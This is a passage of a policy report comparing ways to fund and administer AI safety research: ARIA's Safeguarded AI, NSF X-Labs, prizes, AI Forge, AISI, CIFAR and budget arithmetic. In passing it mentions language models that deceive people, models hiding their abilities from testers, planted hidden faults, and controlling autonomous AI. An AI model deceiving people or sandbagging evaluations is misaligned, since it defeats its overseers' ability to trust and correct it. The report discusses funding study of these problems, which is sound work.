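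### Safeguarded AI, a managed program that changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built its £59 million Safeguarded AI program around the ideas of David Dalrymple, its first programme director (ARIA's term for a program manager). He wanted people to be able to use AI in systems such as power grids without having to trust it.

In his scheme, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of the safety requirements, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid and prove that it met the specification. A small program that people trusted would check the proof. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper, and hoped a working example would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind one. The guarantee depends on the model and the specification, so the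 proof won't cover anything the engineers leave out of them.

Work began in mid-2024. Some teams were to develop the mathematical language and software, and others were to test the results in real industries. ARIA planned a single £18 million award, about 30 percent of the budget, for a nonprofit that would do the machine learning. ARIA asked this nonprofit to "push the frontier on organisational governance and security standards", because careless handling of the AI capabilities could cause widespread harm. ARIA also offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months each while they wrote full proposals.

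ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would more likely than not reject every team. The chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, which Dalrymple hadn't realized he could do. The chief executive agreed, and they stopped it.

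His reason was that he now thought AI companies would soon produce most of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected.

ARIA then also cancelled the second round of industrial projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the program was based on the assumption that companies might not release high-risk AI to the public, which would have left room for a safer way to deploy it. Companies released it anyway. Existing industrial projects could continue to their planned end. In one of them, led by the start-up HASH, the team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

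Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, replaced Dalrymple, and he stayed on as an adviser. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a new plan dated May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools and reduces the program to two technical areas:

- Tooling, which ARIA had fully funded by then, covers the underlying theory, software in which many AI agents can write and check proofs at once, and ways for people to review what the agents did. It also includes social science on who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk.
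- Applications now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA wants teams to build important software that carries machine-checked proofs of its key security properties.

The precedent is HACMS, a DARPA program led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. Its teams built software with such proofs and let attackers try to break it on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The software withstood the attacks. But proofs for large systems have always taken too much human labor, and Ammann is counting on AI to supply it. Her plan cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

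The theory money went mostly to mathematicians and computer scientists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active teams at Oxford, York, Bristol, Birmingham, Pisa and Tallinn, as well as two independent researchers. It marks others as closed, including teams at Edinburgh and University College London, which may only mean that their contracts ended on schedule. New cybersecurity teams can apply at any time. ARIA reviews applications each quarter and reserves the right to fund none. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate partner attacks what they build. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

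ARIA noticed that the reason for the award had disappeared and kept £18 million for something else. This is a strong example of the main advantage of managed programs, because a conventional review panel would probably have done its job by scoring the proposals and funding the best one. However, the applicants had spent months on proposals that nobody would now fund.

The decision also rested on one person's forecast, which so far looks right about what AI models can do. But ARIA may not have replaced everything it gave up. Under the old plan, a nonprofit with strict governance would have held the most sensitive capabilities. If those capabilities arrive "by default" instead, companies that never agreed to ARIA's conditions will hold them, and the program's tools will depend on models those companies control. Ammann lists as an open question whether the leading models will stay reasonably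 steerable through 2030.

The program's purpose has also changed. Ammann considers early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. A proven firewall around a water system would protect the public from an attacker with a powerful AI, and perhaps from the AI itself. This is still AI safety research, but it is quite different from ARIA's 2024 goal of showing how to deploy powerful AI safely. A legislature that wants money to stay on one problem should write that problem into the program's terms, though the program manager will then have less freedom to respond to events.

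### Independent laboratories and NSF's X-Labs

Some projects need engineers, managers and scientists to work together full time for years, which a university department can't easily arrange. Convergent Research, the nonprofit that Marblestone leads, has launched ten focused research organizations to do this kind of work. He credits them with a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins, and with software that companies now use in AI for mathematics. Marblestone is an advocate of the model, and Rodriques himself calls it "still an experiment". Nobody has compared the organizations with other ways of spending the money.

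Founders of a new organization should be able to say exactly what they will build and who will use it. Marblestone thinks a new organization is probably unnecessary if an existing institution could do the job with more money. Rodriques recommends committing about five years of funding at the start and then closing the organization or turning it into something else, though he would vary the length with the task.

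NSF is now trying something similar with public money. It announced the plan as Tech Labs in December 2025 and asked for comments. In May 2026 it renamed the plan X-Labs and promised up to $1.5 billion over the next decade.

In Phase 0, NSF gives a team about nine months and up to $1.5 million to organize and plan. NSF then decides whether the team may enter Phase 1, which pays $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years. A Phase 2 on the same scale can follow. If every lab went through Phases 1 and 2, $1.5 billion would fund about 37 labs at the minimum funding and duration, or five at the maximum.

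The senior people must work for the lab full time by the start of Phase 1. The lab must also pass an "autonomy factor test" by controlling its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property. A university can host a lab only if it gives up those powers over the lab. In its solicitation, NSF says it expects decisions "in days not weeks". The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the plan but warned that the way universities award tenure might keep their faculty and students from taking part.

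NSF uses other transactions for these awards and pays only after a team has met an agreed milestone, which protects the taxpayer from paying for years of activity with no result. The team proposes the milestones, and both sides can renegotiate them. This arrangement may suit a team building a microscope better than one trying to understand why a language model deceives people, because nobody knows in advance what partial progress on the second problem would look like. A cautious team could also propose easy milestones to make sure it can pay its salaries. NSF has tried to discourage this by promising to reward major progress even when a team misses some of its targets.

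Flexibility has also left applicants uncertain about the rules. R&D World reported in July 2026 that webinar audiences who asked about eligibility, ownership and selection were repeatedly told that the answer depended on the case. Proposals on quantum systems were due that month, but NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams. NSF plans for those teams to start full-time work in September 2027, 21 months after it first announced the program.

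None of the five X-Labs topics so far is about AI safety. They cover scientific instruments, quantum systems, biological sequences, the physical limits of computation, and AI for physical systems. NSF has named seven teams for Phase 0 awards in scientific instruments, one of them from Convergent Research, so there are no results to judge yet.

A safety lab would face two obstacles even if NSF added a suitable topic. The agency excludes technologies that already attract substantial private investment and projects that mainly build testbeds. The second exclusion might rule out a shared facility for testing AI models, which is one of the more obvious uses for this kind of organization. But NSF asked the public in September 2026 to suggest further topics, and it could write the exclusions differently for a new one.

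### Prizes

The sponsor of a prize doesn't have to guess who will succeed. Anyone can try, including people without a university post or a record in the field. If they all fail, the sponsor pays nothing and the contestants bear their own costs.

A bill in Congress, the AI Grand Challenges Act, would have NSF run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million each. Neither chamber acted on the bill after its sponsors introduced it in 2024, and they have since reintroduced it, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*. Most of the competitions would reward people for using AI to solve problems in areas such as health, energy and cybersecurity, with at least $10 million for a breakthrough on cancer. One component would address faults in AI systems themselves, including bias and the difficulty of explaining what a system does. The prizes would depend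 on contributions from other federal agencies, state and local governments, companies and nonprofits.

The sponsors call prizes "cost-effective" and note that the federal government has overseen hundreds of them in the past 15 years, but that number doesn't show whether prizes produced more than grants would have.

Judging entries is the hard part of running a prize for AI safety research. Suppose a sponsor offered $1 million for a method that explains why a model gave a particular answer. The judges could not tell a true explanation from a convincing false one unless they already knew why the model gave that answer. They could instead train a model with a hidden fault and ask contestants to find it, which would give a clear winner. But a method that finds planted faults might still miss faults that arise in ordinary training, and contestants would work on finding planted ones because that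 wins the prize.

Cost would also limit who enters. A university team can't spend a year's computing budget on a small chance of winning $1 million. An AI company can, but it might have done the work anyway. DARPA and other sponsors sometimes pay selected teams to compete. This allows teams to enter that couldn't otherwise afford to, but the sponsor has to choose among applicants, as it would with grants.

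### Matching the form to the problem

None of these studies measured AI safety research, so matching forms of support to safety problems is a matter of judgment. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can define success in advance. If nobody can, a program manager has no target and milestones mean little, so it makes more sense to fund many researchers and let them change direction. If success is easy to define but requires several kinds of expertise, a managed program has the advantage.

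A government starting with a small budget would probably do best with project grants. They can reach researchers whom private funders overlook, and one mistaken forecast can't redirect the whole program. A managed program needs an unusually capable manager, and an independent laboratory needs more money than the entire budgets of most current safety programs. The Alignment Project, which includes advice from AISI's staff, falls between project grants and a managed program.

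| Safety problem | Form of support | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems about what a learning system can guarantee | Project grants of three years or more, or long-term funding for a few people | The results may not apply to real models |
| New ways to read a model's internal states | Many small first grants, with larger ones for methods that work | The best teams leave for private money before the second round |
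| A fault in a model that people are already using | Small grants with decisions in days or weeks | Quick decisions favor researchers whom the funder already knows |
| Secure software for power or water systems | A managed program with separate teams to build and attack | The manager's forecast may be wrong, or the aim may drift |
| Shared tools for testing AI agents | A focused research organization | The tools may be out of date when the money ends |
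| Resistance to a well-defined kind of attack | A prize, with some paid places for university teams | Contestants may learn to beat the test without fixing the weakness |
| Effects of AI on hospitals or banks | Project grants that include the affected institution | Findings from one institution may not hold in another |

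## Choosing who runs the program

AISI can advise the scientists it funds through the Alignment Project because it employs its own alignment researchers. An agency without such researchers could distribute the same £27 million, but only as ordinary project grants. A government that wants a particular kind of program therefore has to decide which of its existing bodies could run it, or whether to pay someone outside government.

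The program's administrator needs enough technical knowledge to tell a promising idea from one that is merely well written. It also has to act before the models under study go out of use. It needs some independence from ministers, who may want an awkward finding kept quiet, and from the AI companies whose products the researchers examine. Some projects will produce findings that are dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a cyberattack, so the administrator needs people and rules for deciding who may see them. It needs enough staff to do all this as well as read applications and negotiate awards.

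The entries below are rough judgments, and a good director or a hostile minister could change any of them.

| Administrator | Technical expertise | Speed | Independence | Sensitive findings | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General science agency (NSF) | Broad, much of it from outside reviewers | Slow | Good when choosing projects, poor protection for the budget | Set up for open research | Mostly in place |
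| AI institute inside a ministry (AISI) | Deep | Fast for small grants | Close to ministers, and needs companies' cooperation | Good | Takes researchers away from testing |
| Defense research agency (DARPA) | Depends on the program manager | Fast once a program exists | Tied to military priorities | Good | Few officials, plus contractors |
| National academy | Can call on leading scientists, but few AI safety specialists on staff | Slow | Good | Some experience | Would have to hire |
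| Nonprofit intermediary | Varies widely | Potentially fast | Depends on its contract and other clients | Varies | Supplies its own, for a fee |

### A general science agency

NSF already has most of what it would need to run the program. It receives proposals, recruits reviewers and pays universities year-round, so Congress could add AI safety to its work without creating an office. It also has experience sharing programs with other agencies and private funders. Boston University's *Limited Submission Funding Opportunity* (2023) describes a competition for national AI research institutes that NSF led with NIST, the Defense Department, the Simons Foundation, Intel and the bank Capital One.

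But NSF relies on outside reviewers for much of its expertise. Most machine learning researchers know much more about making models accurate than about alignment, so they may mark down a proposal that a specialist would find exciting. NSF could recruit more reviewers from AISI, CAISI and the safety nonprofits, but these are also the people most likely to be applying or to be friends with the applicants.

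Peer review gives NSF some independence from politicians in choosing projects, but it can't protect the agency's budget. *The Week of Feb 23 2026* (2026), a news digest from the American Institute of Physics, reported that NSF had been without a permanent director since April 2025. The last one resigned amid widespread grant cuts, a White House proposal to halve the agency's budget, and the threat of staff cuts. A safety program at NSF would face the same problems, however good its peer review.

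NSF is best suited to research that people can publish without security concerns, such as a theorem about learning systems. A study of how to strip the safeguards from a widely used model might raise such concerns, and a panel of reviewers from a dozen universities is a poor setting for discussing the details.

### AI Forge and the defense research agency

AI Forge is meant to combine the strengths of several administrators. The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, called for the program. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), the White House science office led work on the plan, which incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 public comments.

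Before inviting proposals, the agencies held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and drew the program's research challenges partly from it, according to the applicants' guide from DARPA and NSF. On June 1 they asked universities what they could contribute, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses. The forum that DARPA and NSF set up had closed its first round of applications by late August, 13 months after the White House published the plan.

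*Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) charts the resulting structure. Marge is the DARPA program manager in charge. DARPA is the lead agency and NSF the co-lead. The program has a Governing Council, a scientific advisory board formed by the AI companies, and a separate advisory board for national security. CAISI helps guide the research agenda.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. Only NSF and CAISI are outside defense and intelligence. Riverside Research handles the calls and subcontracts for the council, and GovSignals, a private company, runs the software platform.

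Marge's slides contrast "multi-year, rigid government procurement" with AI Forge's six-month cycles. Six months is roughly the interval between calls, and each project lasts a year. DARPA's ordinary calls are not especially quick before the proposal deadline. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a DARPA call from Marge's own office, gave researchers 76 days from posting to submit full proposals, only 12 days less than NSF allowed before the first deadline of its 2023 safety program. DARPA can move faster later, because a program manager can redirect or stop a project without waiting for a panel.

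AI Forge revised its agenda quickly. It began in June with fifteen challenges in three areas. By October the sponsors had published a second list, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes as nine challenges in four areas. The new area, AI assurance, concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One of the new challenges is to control AI systems that do research and development on their own. Few science agencies would rewrite a call that fast, and a legislature couldn't rewrite a statute that fast. But a team that lost in the first round can resubmit only if its idea fits the new list, so some of the summer's work may have been wasted.

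The program's independence is more doubtful, partly because a program led from the Pentagon can get caught up in the Pentagon's disputes. Anthropic refused to give the department unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). AI Forge promises universities access to the leading companies' models, and another such dispute could cut researchers off from one company's models partway through a study.

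The companies also have a good deal of influence over the program, and they helped define the challenges. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request for information, warned universities that DARPA could show their responses to advisers from AI companies. DARPA also tells the companies that taking part lets them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. It makes sense to involve the companies because they know their models best and universities can't build anything comparable. Still, a company with a say in the questions may steer researchers away from its own weak points, perhaps without meaning to. The Governing Council's power to make the final choice is a partial safeguard.

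DARPA is better prepared than NSF for findings that nobody should publish. It asked each university about its ability to support classified research or work with controlled unclassified information, which is government information that isn't secret but that the law restricts. AI Forge has made little use of that capacity so far, because its projects must qualify as fundamental research, which universities normally publish.

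### What a nonprofit in the middle gains and costs

Riverside Research gives DARPA and NSF a single organization to deal with, so officials don't have to negotiate separately with every winning university under rules that differ between the two agencies. An intermediary can also hire people faster than the civil service can, and let them go when the program ends. An outside administrator may be the only way for an agency with a legal limit on its number of experts, such as CAISI, to run a program.

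The saving in time is less certain, because DARPA evidently expected delays even with a nonprofit in charge. It asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard clauses within 30 days of selection. It asked those that had not to explain which requirements usually delayed them, such as publication restrictions or intellectual property.

An intermediary also keeps some of the money it handles. Suppose, for illustration, that it keeps 7 percent. The first round of AI Forge capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead, so ten projects at the cap would cost $15 million, and the intermediary would keep about $1 million a year. That might pay for five officials. A government should compare the intermediary's fee with the cost of hiring its own staff. An intermediary is good value for a program that will last three years, or that the agency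 can't staff. For a permanent program, hiring the five officials is probably better, since the agency then keeps what they learn.

Accountability is also weaker. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but generally not records that only a contractor holds. A team with a complaint may find responsibility split among Riverside Research, which negotiated the terms; the council, which made the decision; and DARPA, which wrote the rules.

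An intermediary may also have interests of its own. Riverside Research (2026) announced in October that it and Oklahoma State University had won DARPA funding to develop a radar sensor. It therefore depends on DARPA for research money while administering a DARPA program, and it may need some of the universities in that program as research partners. This case looks harmless because Oklahoma State is not among the 129 institutions that GovSignals lists for AI Forge, and Riverside Research doesn't select the projects. If an intermediary did select the projects, the government would need strict rules about the intermediary's other work.

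It is too early to say whether the arrangement works. After the first round closed, GovSignals' page still listed no active projects or published results.

The Federation of American Scientists has recommended a more permanent intermediary, a NIST Foundation that would increase collaboration with the private sector and bring in private investment. It could presumably pay for outside research related to CAISI's work. The foundation would keep the experience that a contractor takes away when a program ends, but it would also have to satisfy its donors.

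### Canada's use of CIFAR

When Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024, it put CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, in charge of research that scientists propose themselves. CIFAR is a charity that already knew the field and had long run much of the national AI strategy. The National Research Council, a government body, took on the projects that the government directs.

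By February 2026, CIFAR's part of the institute had sixteen research projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four newest, which belong to the Alignment Project. One uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents. Another develops statistical methods for failures so rare that ordinary testing would never reveal them. A third studies whether corrective training after release can be trusted as a safeguard, and the last uses simulated data from particle physics to study how models learn. CIFAR takes a broad view of safety, and has also funded work on fake evidence in the courts and on AI's unequal treatment of different languages.

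Each of the four projects gets C$165,000 for one year, plus computing resources and expert support, with a possible second year. At recent exchange rates, the cash award is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's average grant. The four awards total C$660,000, so the C$1 million in the announcement's title presumably also covers some extensions or the computing.

The Canadian arrangement avoids some of AI Forge's complications. CIFAR doesn't need an outside company to find researchers, and it was working with Canadian AI scientists long before the safety institute existed. Joining the Alignment Project also let CIFAR take part in an international effort without creating one.

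But familiarity has a drawback, because these awards did little to bring in newcomers. Three of the four lead researchers, all except the leader of the particle physics project, hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so CIFAR was already supporting them. They may well have been the best applicants, since the chairs go to leading scientists. A government using an intermediary like CIFAR could ask it to report how many winners it had never funded before.

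Ministers also have less influence over CIFAR than over an office inside a department, though they still have some. The governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec support it, along with foundations, individuals and corporations. Because it has several funders, no single one can easily dictate its choices, but corporate donations would be a concern if they came from companies whose models CIFAR's researchers were examining.

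### Testing models and funding research in one body

AISI built up its grants in stages. The first it delivered were the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which it announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and ran with two public research funders that already had experience funding universities. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, a few weeks after the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and focuses on four security challenges. AISI sometimes provides computing power as well as money. The Alignment Project followed later in 2025.

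AISI's largest program deals with alignment, even though it came after a name change that might have suggested ministers wanted only work on immediate security threats.

One argument for having the same body test models and fund research is that its staff know where the tests fail. A scientist who has spent months testing whether a model was hiding its abilities can see which applicant's method would have helped. The UK AI Security Institute tells Challenge Fund applicants that their work could inform its testing of real models and its policy advice. By contrast, a finding from an NSF grant may not reach a testing institute until someone there happens to read the journal article.

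AISI's scientists can also improve a project before it starts. In the Challenge Fund, each shortlisted applicant works on the full application with a research sponsor from the institute, typically for about two weeks. Newcomers probably benefit most, since they may bring a good idea from another field but not know what has already failed in AI safety.

This help takes time from scarce staff. The Challenge Fund's £5 million would fund 25 projects at the maximum award of £200,000, or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. Each project needs a sponsor and regular progress meetings. If two people had each spent an hour on every one of the Alignment Project's roughly 800 applications, the reviews would have taken about 1,600 hours, or roughly one person's working year. At a testing institute, this work takes up researchers' time, and an urgent new model can arrive for testing in the middle of a grant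 round.

The arrangement also has the same scientists design AISI's tests and choose which projects to fund, so they may overlook the same danger in both. The Challenge Fund favors research that matches AISI's priorities, though it accepts other topics. A university researcher who thinks AISI's tests are badly designed would have to ask AISI for money to prove it. AISI might agree, but many researchers wouldn't risk applying.

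A testing body also needs the companies' goodwill. CAISI evaluates American models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can stop cooperating. If CAISI also gave grants, it might hesitate to fund a project likely to embarrass a company whose next model it hoped to test.

CAISI's recent history shows how much politics can affect a technical institute. It was renamed after the government adopted the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's duties, including testing models, developing guidelines, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, but it does not list making grants.

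In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the center, The Daily Signal reported. Chris Fall became director instead and left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names Arvind Raman, who had taken over at NIST only on June 30, as the acting director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that officials had also told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out an executive order.

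News emerged in October of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, cites a White House official who attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

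Some of these decisions may be sensible. A government that is deciding whether a model is safe to release needs its testers close at hand, and a public report on a model's hacking abilities could help hackers. A grant program needs nearly the opposite conditions, because its researchers have to plan two or three years ahead and publish results that ministers may dislike. If CAISI had been the only federal funder of AI safety research in 2026, universities would have dealt with two leaders in four months and wondered whether the pause on reports would extend to them.

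Britain has had less turmoil, but AISI is moving to the prime minister's office, which also brings its grants closer to politics. Combining the two jobs makes the most sense for small, fast grants whose results the testers will use themselves, as in the Challenge Fund. For larger and longer awards, a research funder could hold the money while the institute's scientists help write the call and judge the applications. That would keep much of the expertise and make a change of minister less likely to interrupt the research.

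### The National Academy of Sciences

H.R. 6402 would bypass all of these agencies and give the job to "the Director of the National Academy of Sciences". The Academy's head is a president, but a committee could easily correct the title. It is harder to decide whether the Academy should run a grant program at all.

The Academy is private, so the White House can't appoint or dismiss its leader. The Academy can call on eminent scientists in almost any field, and it has produced classified studies for the government. But it usually produces reports written by committees of volunteers, which often take more than a year. A grant program needs a permanent staff to choose among hundreds of proposals and then supervise the winners.

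The best precedent for having the National Academy of Sciences run the program is its Gulf Research Program. In their criminal settlements over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP and Transocean agreed to pay the Academy $500 million to spend over 30 years on research, education and monitoring related to offshore safety, human health and the environment around the Gulf of Mexico. The Academy has since awarded grants and fellowships on all of these subjects.

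The Gulf program shows that the Academy can run a grant program of a relevant size. Its $500 million over 30 years averages nearly $17 million a year, more than NSF spent on its 2023 safety program. The Gulf program also shows that the Academy can take money from companies without letting them choose the projects.

The Academy's funding was unusually secure, however. The settlements fixed the total at the start, so the Academy didn't need Congress to renew the funding each year and could spend more than a year consulting and planning before it made its first grants. Offshore safety also changes slowly enough to allow that. H.R. 6402 would give the Academy a year for the proposal alone, so the first grants would probably address AI systems that nobody had built when the planning began.

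The National Academies could run the program without a settlement fund. The Federal Aviation Administration already pays them to manage an airport research program, and a department could pass on an appropriation for AI safety in much the same way. The Academies would then be an intermediary like Riverside Research, with a much stronger scientific reputation and probably a slower pace. They would also depend on that department for money every year, which would reduce the independence that makes them attractive.

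It would also have to recruit grant officers who understand alignment, while foundations and companies are trying to hire the same people. NSF has a head start because it has already run one AI safety program and is helping to lead another.

Congress could instead ask the Academy for only the guiding principles and the review of neglected research areas, both of which resemble the reports it normally writes. NSF could make the grants, with scientists from CAISI and universities advising on the more technical calls. NSF could open a small first round while the Academy is still writing, then adjust the second to fit the Academy's findings.

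## Working out how large the budget should be

H.R. 6402 would have the Academy base its budget request on the number of grants it planned to make. That number alone doesn't determine the budget, because forty new grants could cost $12 million or $36 million in their first year, depending on whether the agency pays for each project a year at a time or all at once.

An official can estimate the budget by adding up the costs of individual projects (the bottom-up method) or by taking a share of a larger figure, such as a country's spending on AI research (the top-down method). The bottom-up method takes more work, but it lets a legislature see what its money would buy.

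### Adding up the awards

Once a program has run long enough for old awards to end as fast as new ones begin, its yearly cost is:

new awards per year × years per award × yearly cost of each award + computing + administration

Suppose an agency makes 40 new awards a year, each lasting three years and costing $300,000 a year. At an American university, $300,000 might pay for a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student, a few weeks of a professor's time and the university's overhead. From the third year on, 120 projects are under way at once, and the awards cost $36 million a year.

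The agency's spending reaches that figure gradually if it pays in yearly installments, but it needs $36 million from the first year if it pays for each project in full at the start. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars and adds administrative costs, calculated as a percentage of the award money.

| Method of payment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installments, awards only | 12.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
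| Installments, with 5% administration | 12.6 | 25.2 | 37.8 |
| Installments, with 10% administration | 13.2 | 26.4 | 39.6 |
| Full payment, awards only | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Full payment, with 5% administration | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Full payment, with 10% administration | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 |

Setting aside a fixed percentage for administration can produce the wrong figure in the first year. Choosing 40 projects takes the same work whether the agency pays for them in installments or in full at the start, but 5 percent comes to $600,000 with installments and $1.8 million with full payment. If each official costs $200,000 a year, those amounts would fund three officials or nine. It is safer to base the administrative budget on the number of staff the program needs.

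Some agencies also keep staff costs out of the program's budget. NSF, for example, covers them from a separate account, Agency Operations and Award Management (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If Congress added $36 million to NSF's research account and nothing to that one, the existing staff would have to handle the extra work.

Computing costs are harder to estimate because projects differ so much. A theorist may need almost no computing, while a team that trains its own models could spend more on it than on salaries. An average of $50,000 a year per project would add $6 million to the annual budget once 120 projects were under way. The safety program's budget could be smaller if grant recipients could use the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared access to computing and data. Taxpayers would still be paying for the computing, but through another program. The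 resource began as a pilot in 2024, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make it permanent, Roll Call reported.

### How installments commit later budgets

Paying grants in installments makes a program look cheap when a legislature is deciding whether to start it. By the third year, though, $24 million of the $36 million budget goes to projects the agency chose earlier. If the legislature then cut the budget by a third, the agency could pay for those projects but make no new awards. An agency that had paid each grant in full at the start could still make 26 new awards.

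If the program closed after three years, the agency would still owe $36 million in installments over the following two years. It would owe nothing if it had paid each grant in full up front. But paying up front has a high initial cost, so a legislature that offers only $12 million in the first year would get 13 projects instead of 40.

Switching from installments to full payment partway through a program temporarily reduces the number of new awards. Suppose the agency switches in its fourth year and its budget stays at $36 million. That year, $24 million goes to older projects, so the agency can pay in full for only 13 new ones. It can afford 26 the next year and 40 again the year after. In all, it loses about a year's worth of new awards.

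NIH went through a similar change when the Trump administration required it to pay for many multi-year grants upfront instead of year by year, as it typically had. Moynihan warned in *Alert* that this would severely damage American science even without a change in the budget. The number of researchers who won an R01, the standard NIH project grant, fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. NIH's leaders acknowledged that the change had probably contributed to the drop among early-career researchers, though more people had also applied.

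NSF has long paid most of its grants in full up front, so an estimate for a safety program there should use the $36 million figure from the start. But NSF can change its methods too. Congress set a target of more than 3,000 new graduate research fellows a year by 2026 and then appropriated $285 million for the fellowships. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks changes in federal research funding, expected that to fund only about 1,100 new fellows if NSF kept paying up front. A legislature that wants a certain number of researchers therefore has to specify how the grants are paid as well as the sum.

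### Checking the figures against real programs

NSF's 2023 safety program is a good check on the example because its planned awards add up exactly to its announced budget. At each of its two deadlines, NSF planned up to five awards of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a maximum of $10 million, the amount it announced for each year. The smaller awards could last three years and the larger ones four, so their limits average about $267,000 and $375,000 a year. The example's $300,000 falls between them.

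NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in this program, or about $1 million each, close to the $900,000 per project in the example. But six of the 11 involve two or three institutions, and counting each institution's part separately gives 18 parts averaging about $600,000. NSF lets institutions apply separately for a joint project, so an official who takes an average from NSF's records should check whether it is per project or per institution.

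The Alignment Project's average of about £450,000 probably overstates the average cash award. The UK AI Security Institute described the £27 million behind it as the total funding "available for alignment research" and said that the money supports computing as well as people. The institute was also planning another round when it announced the awards, and may have meant to keep some of the money for that. The £450,000 is therefore better treated as a ceiling. At that amount, roughly $600,000 per award, 40 new awards a year would cost about $24 million if the agency paid in full. Using the British program as the model instead of the American one would cut the estimate by a third.

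The number of awards also needs justification. One approach is to count the good proposals an earlier program received. AISI shortlisted 101 applications to the Alignment Project, and funding them all at the same average would have cost about £45 million. This is a generous estimate of demand, because reviewers found weaknesses in some of the shortlisted proposals when they read them in full.

Agencies can also run the calculation in reverse, estimating how many awards a reduced budget would fund. Most people would find that number easier to judge than the dollar figure. The White House asked Congress for $4 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, 54 percent less than the year before. According to AIP, NSF expected to make 2,900 competitive awards with that amount, compared with 7,400 in fiscal 2025.

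### Taking a share of AI research spending

The best-known top-down proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by a group of prominent scientists including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which it describes as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. It cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety.

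A share has an advantage over a fixed sum because it grows with the field. If every advance in capability creates new safety problems, a fixed budget of $36 million will cover less of the work each year. Gan builds this idea into his model by assuming that progress in safety depends on safety research's share of computing power, not the absolute amount.

But the result depends heavily on which spending total the share is applied to. One-third of the $700 million or more that NSF invests in AI each year would be at least $233 million. Part of NSF's total goes to using AI in other sciences, and it isn't obvious that funding for, say, an astronomer's image classifier should increase the budget for alignment research. Broader totals make this problem worse. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed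 scientific research*), and one-third of that would be nearly $1.7 billion.

Companies' pledges have the same problem. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 promise to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date for aligning superintelligent systems over four years. Because "to date" fixed the amount, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added computing power.

A high share also encourages agencies to meet their targets by reclassifying work they already fund. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. Bengio and colleagues had a wider category in mind than AI safety research, one that includes reducing bias and building defenses against influence campaigns.

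The one-third figure is presented as a response to the scale of the risk and isn't derived from the cost of any particular research. It is more useful for spotting that safety spending may be too low than for setting a budget. The $10 million a year that NSF put into its 2023 safety program would be about 1.4 percent of its current AI investments. NSF also funds some safety research through other programs, so the real share is higher, but a legislator could reasonably ask by how much.

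### Comparing AI with other safety fields

Another top-down method is to look at what governments spend on making other technologies safe. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses cars as the comparison. Federal researchers crash-test cars with dummies, publish the data and set national standards.

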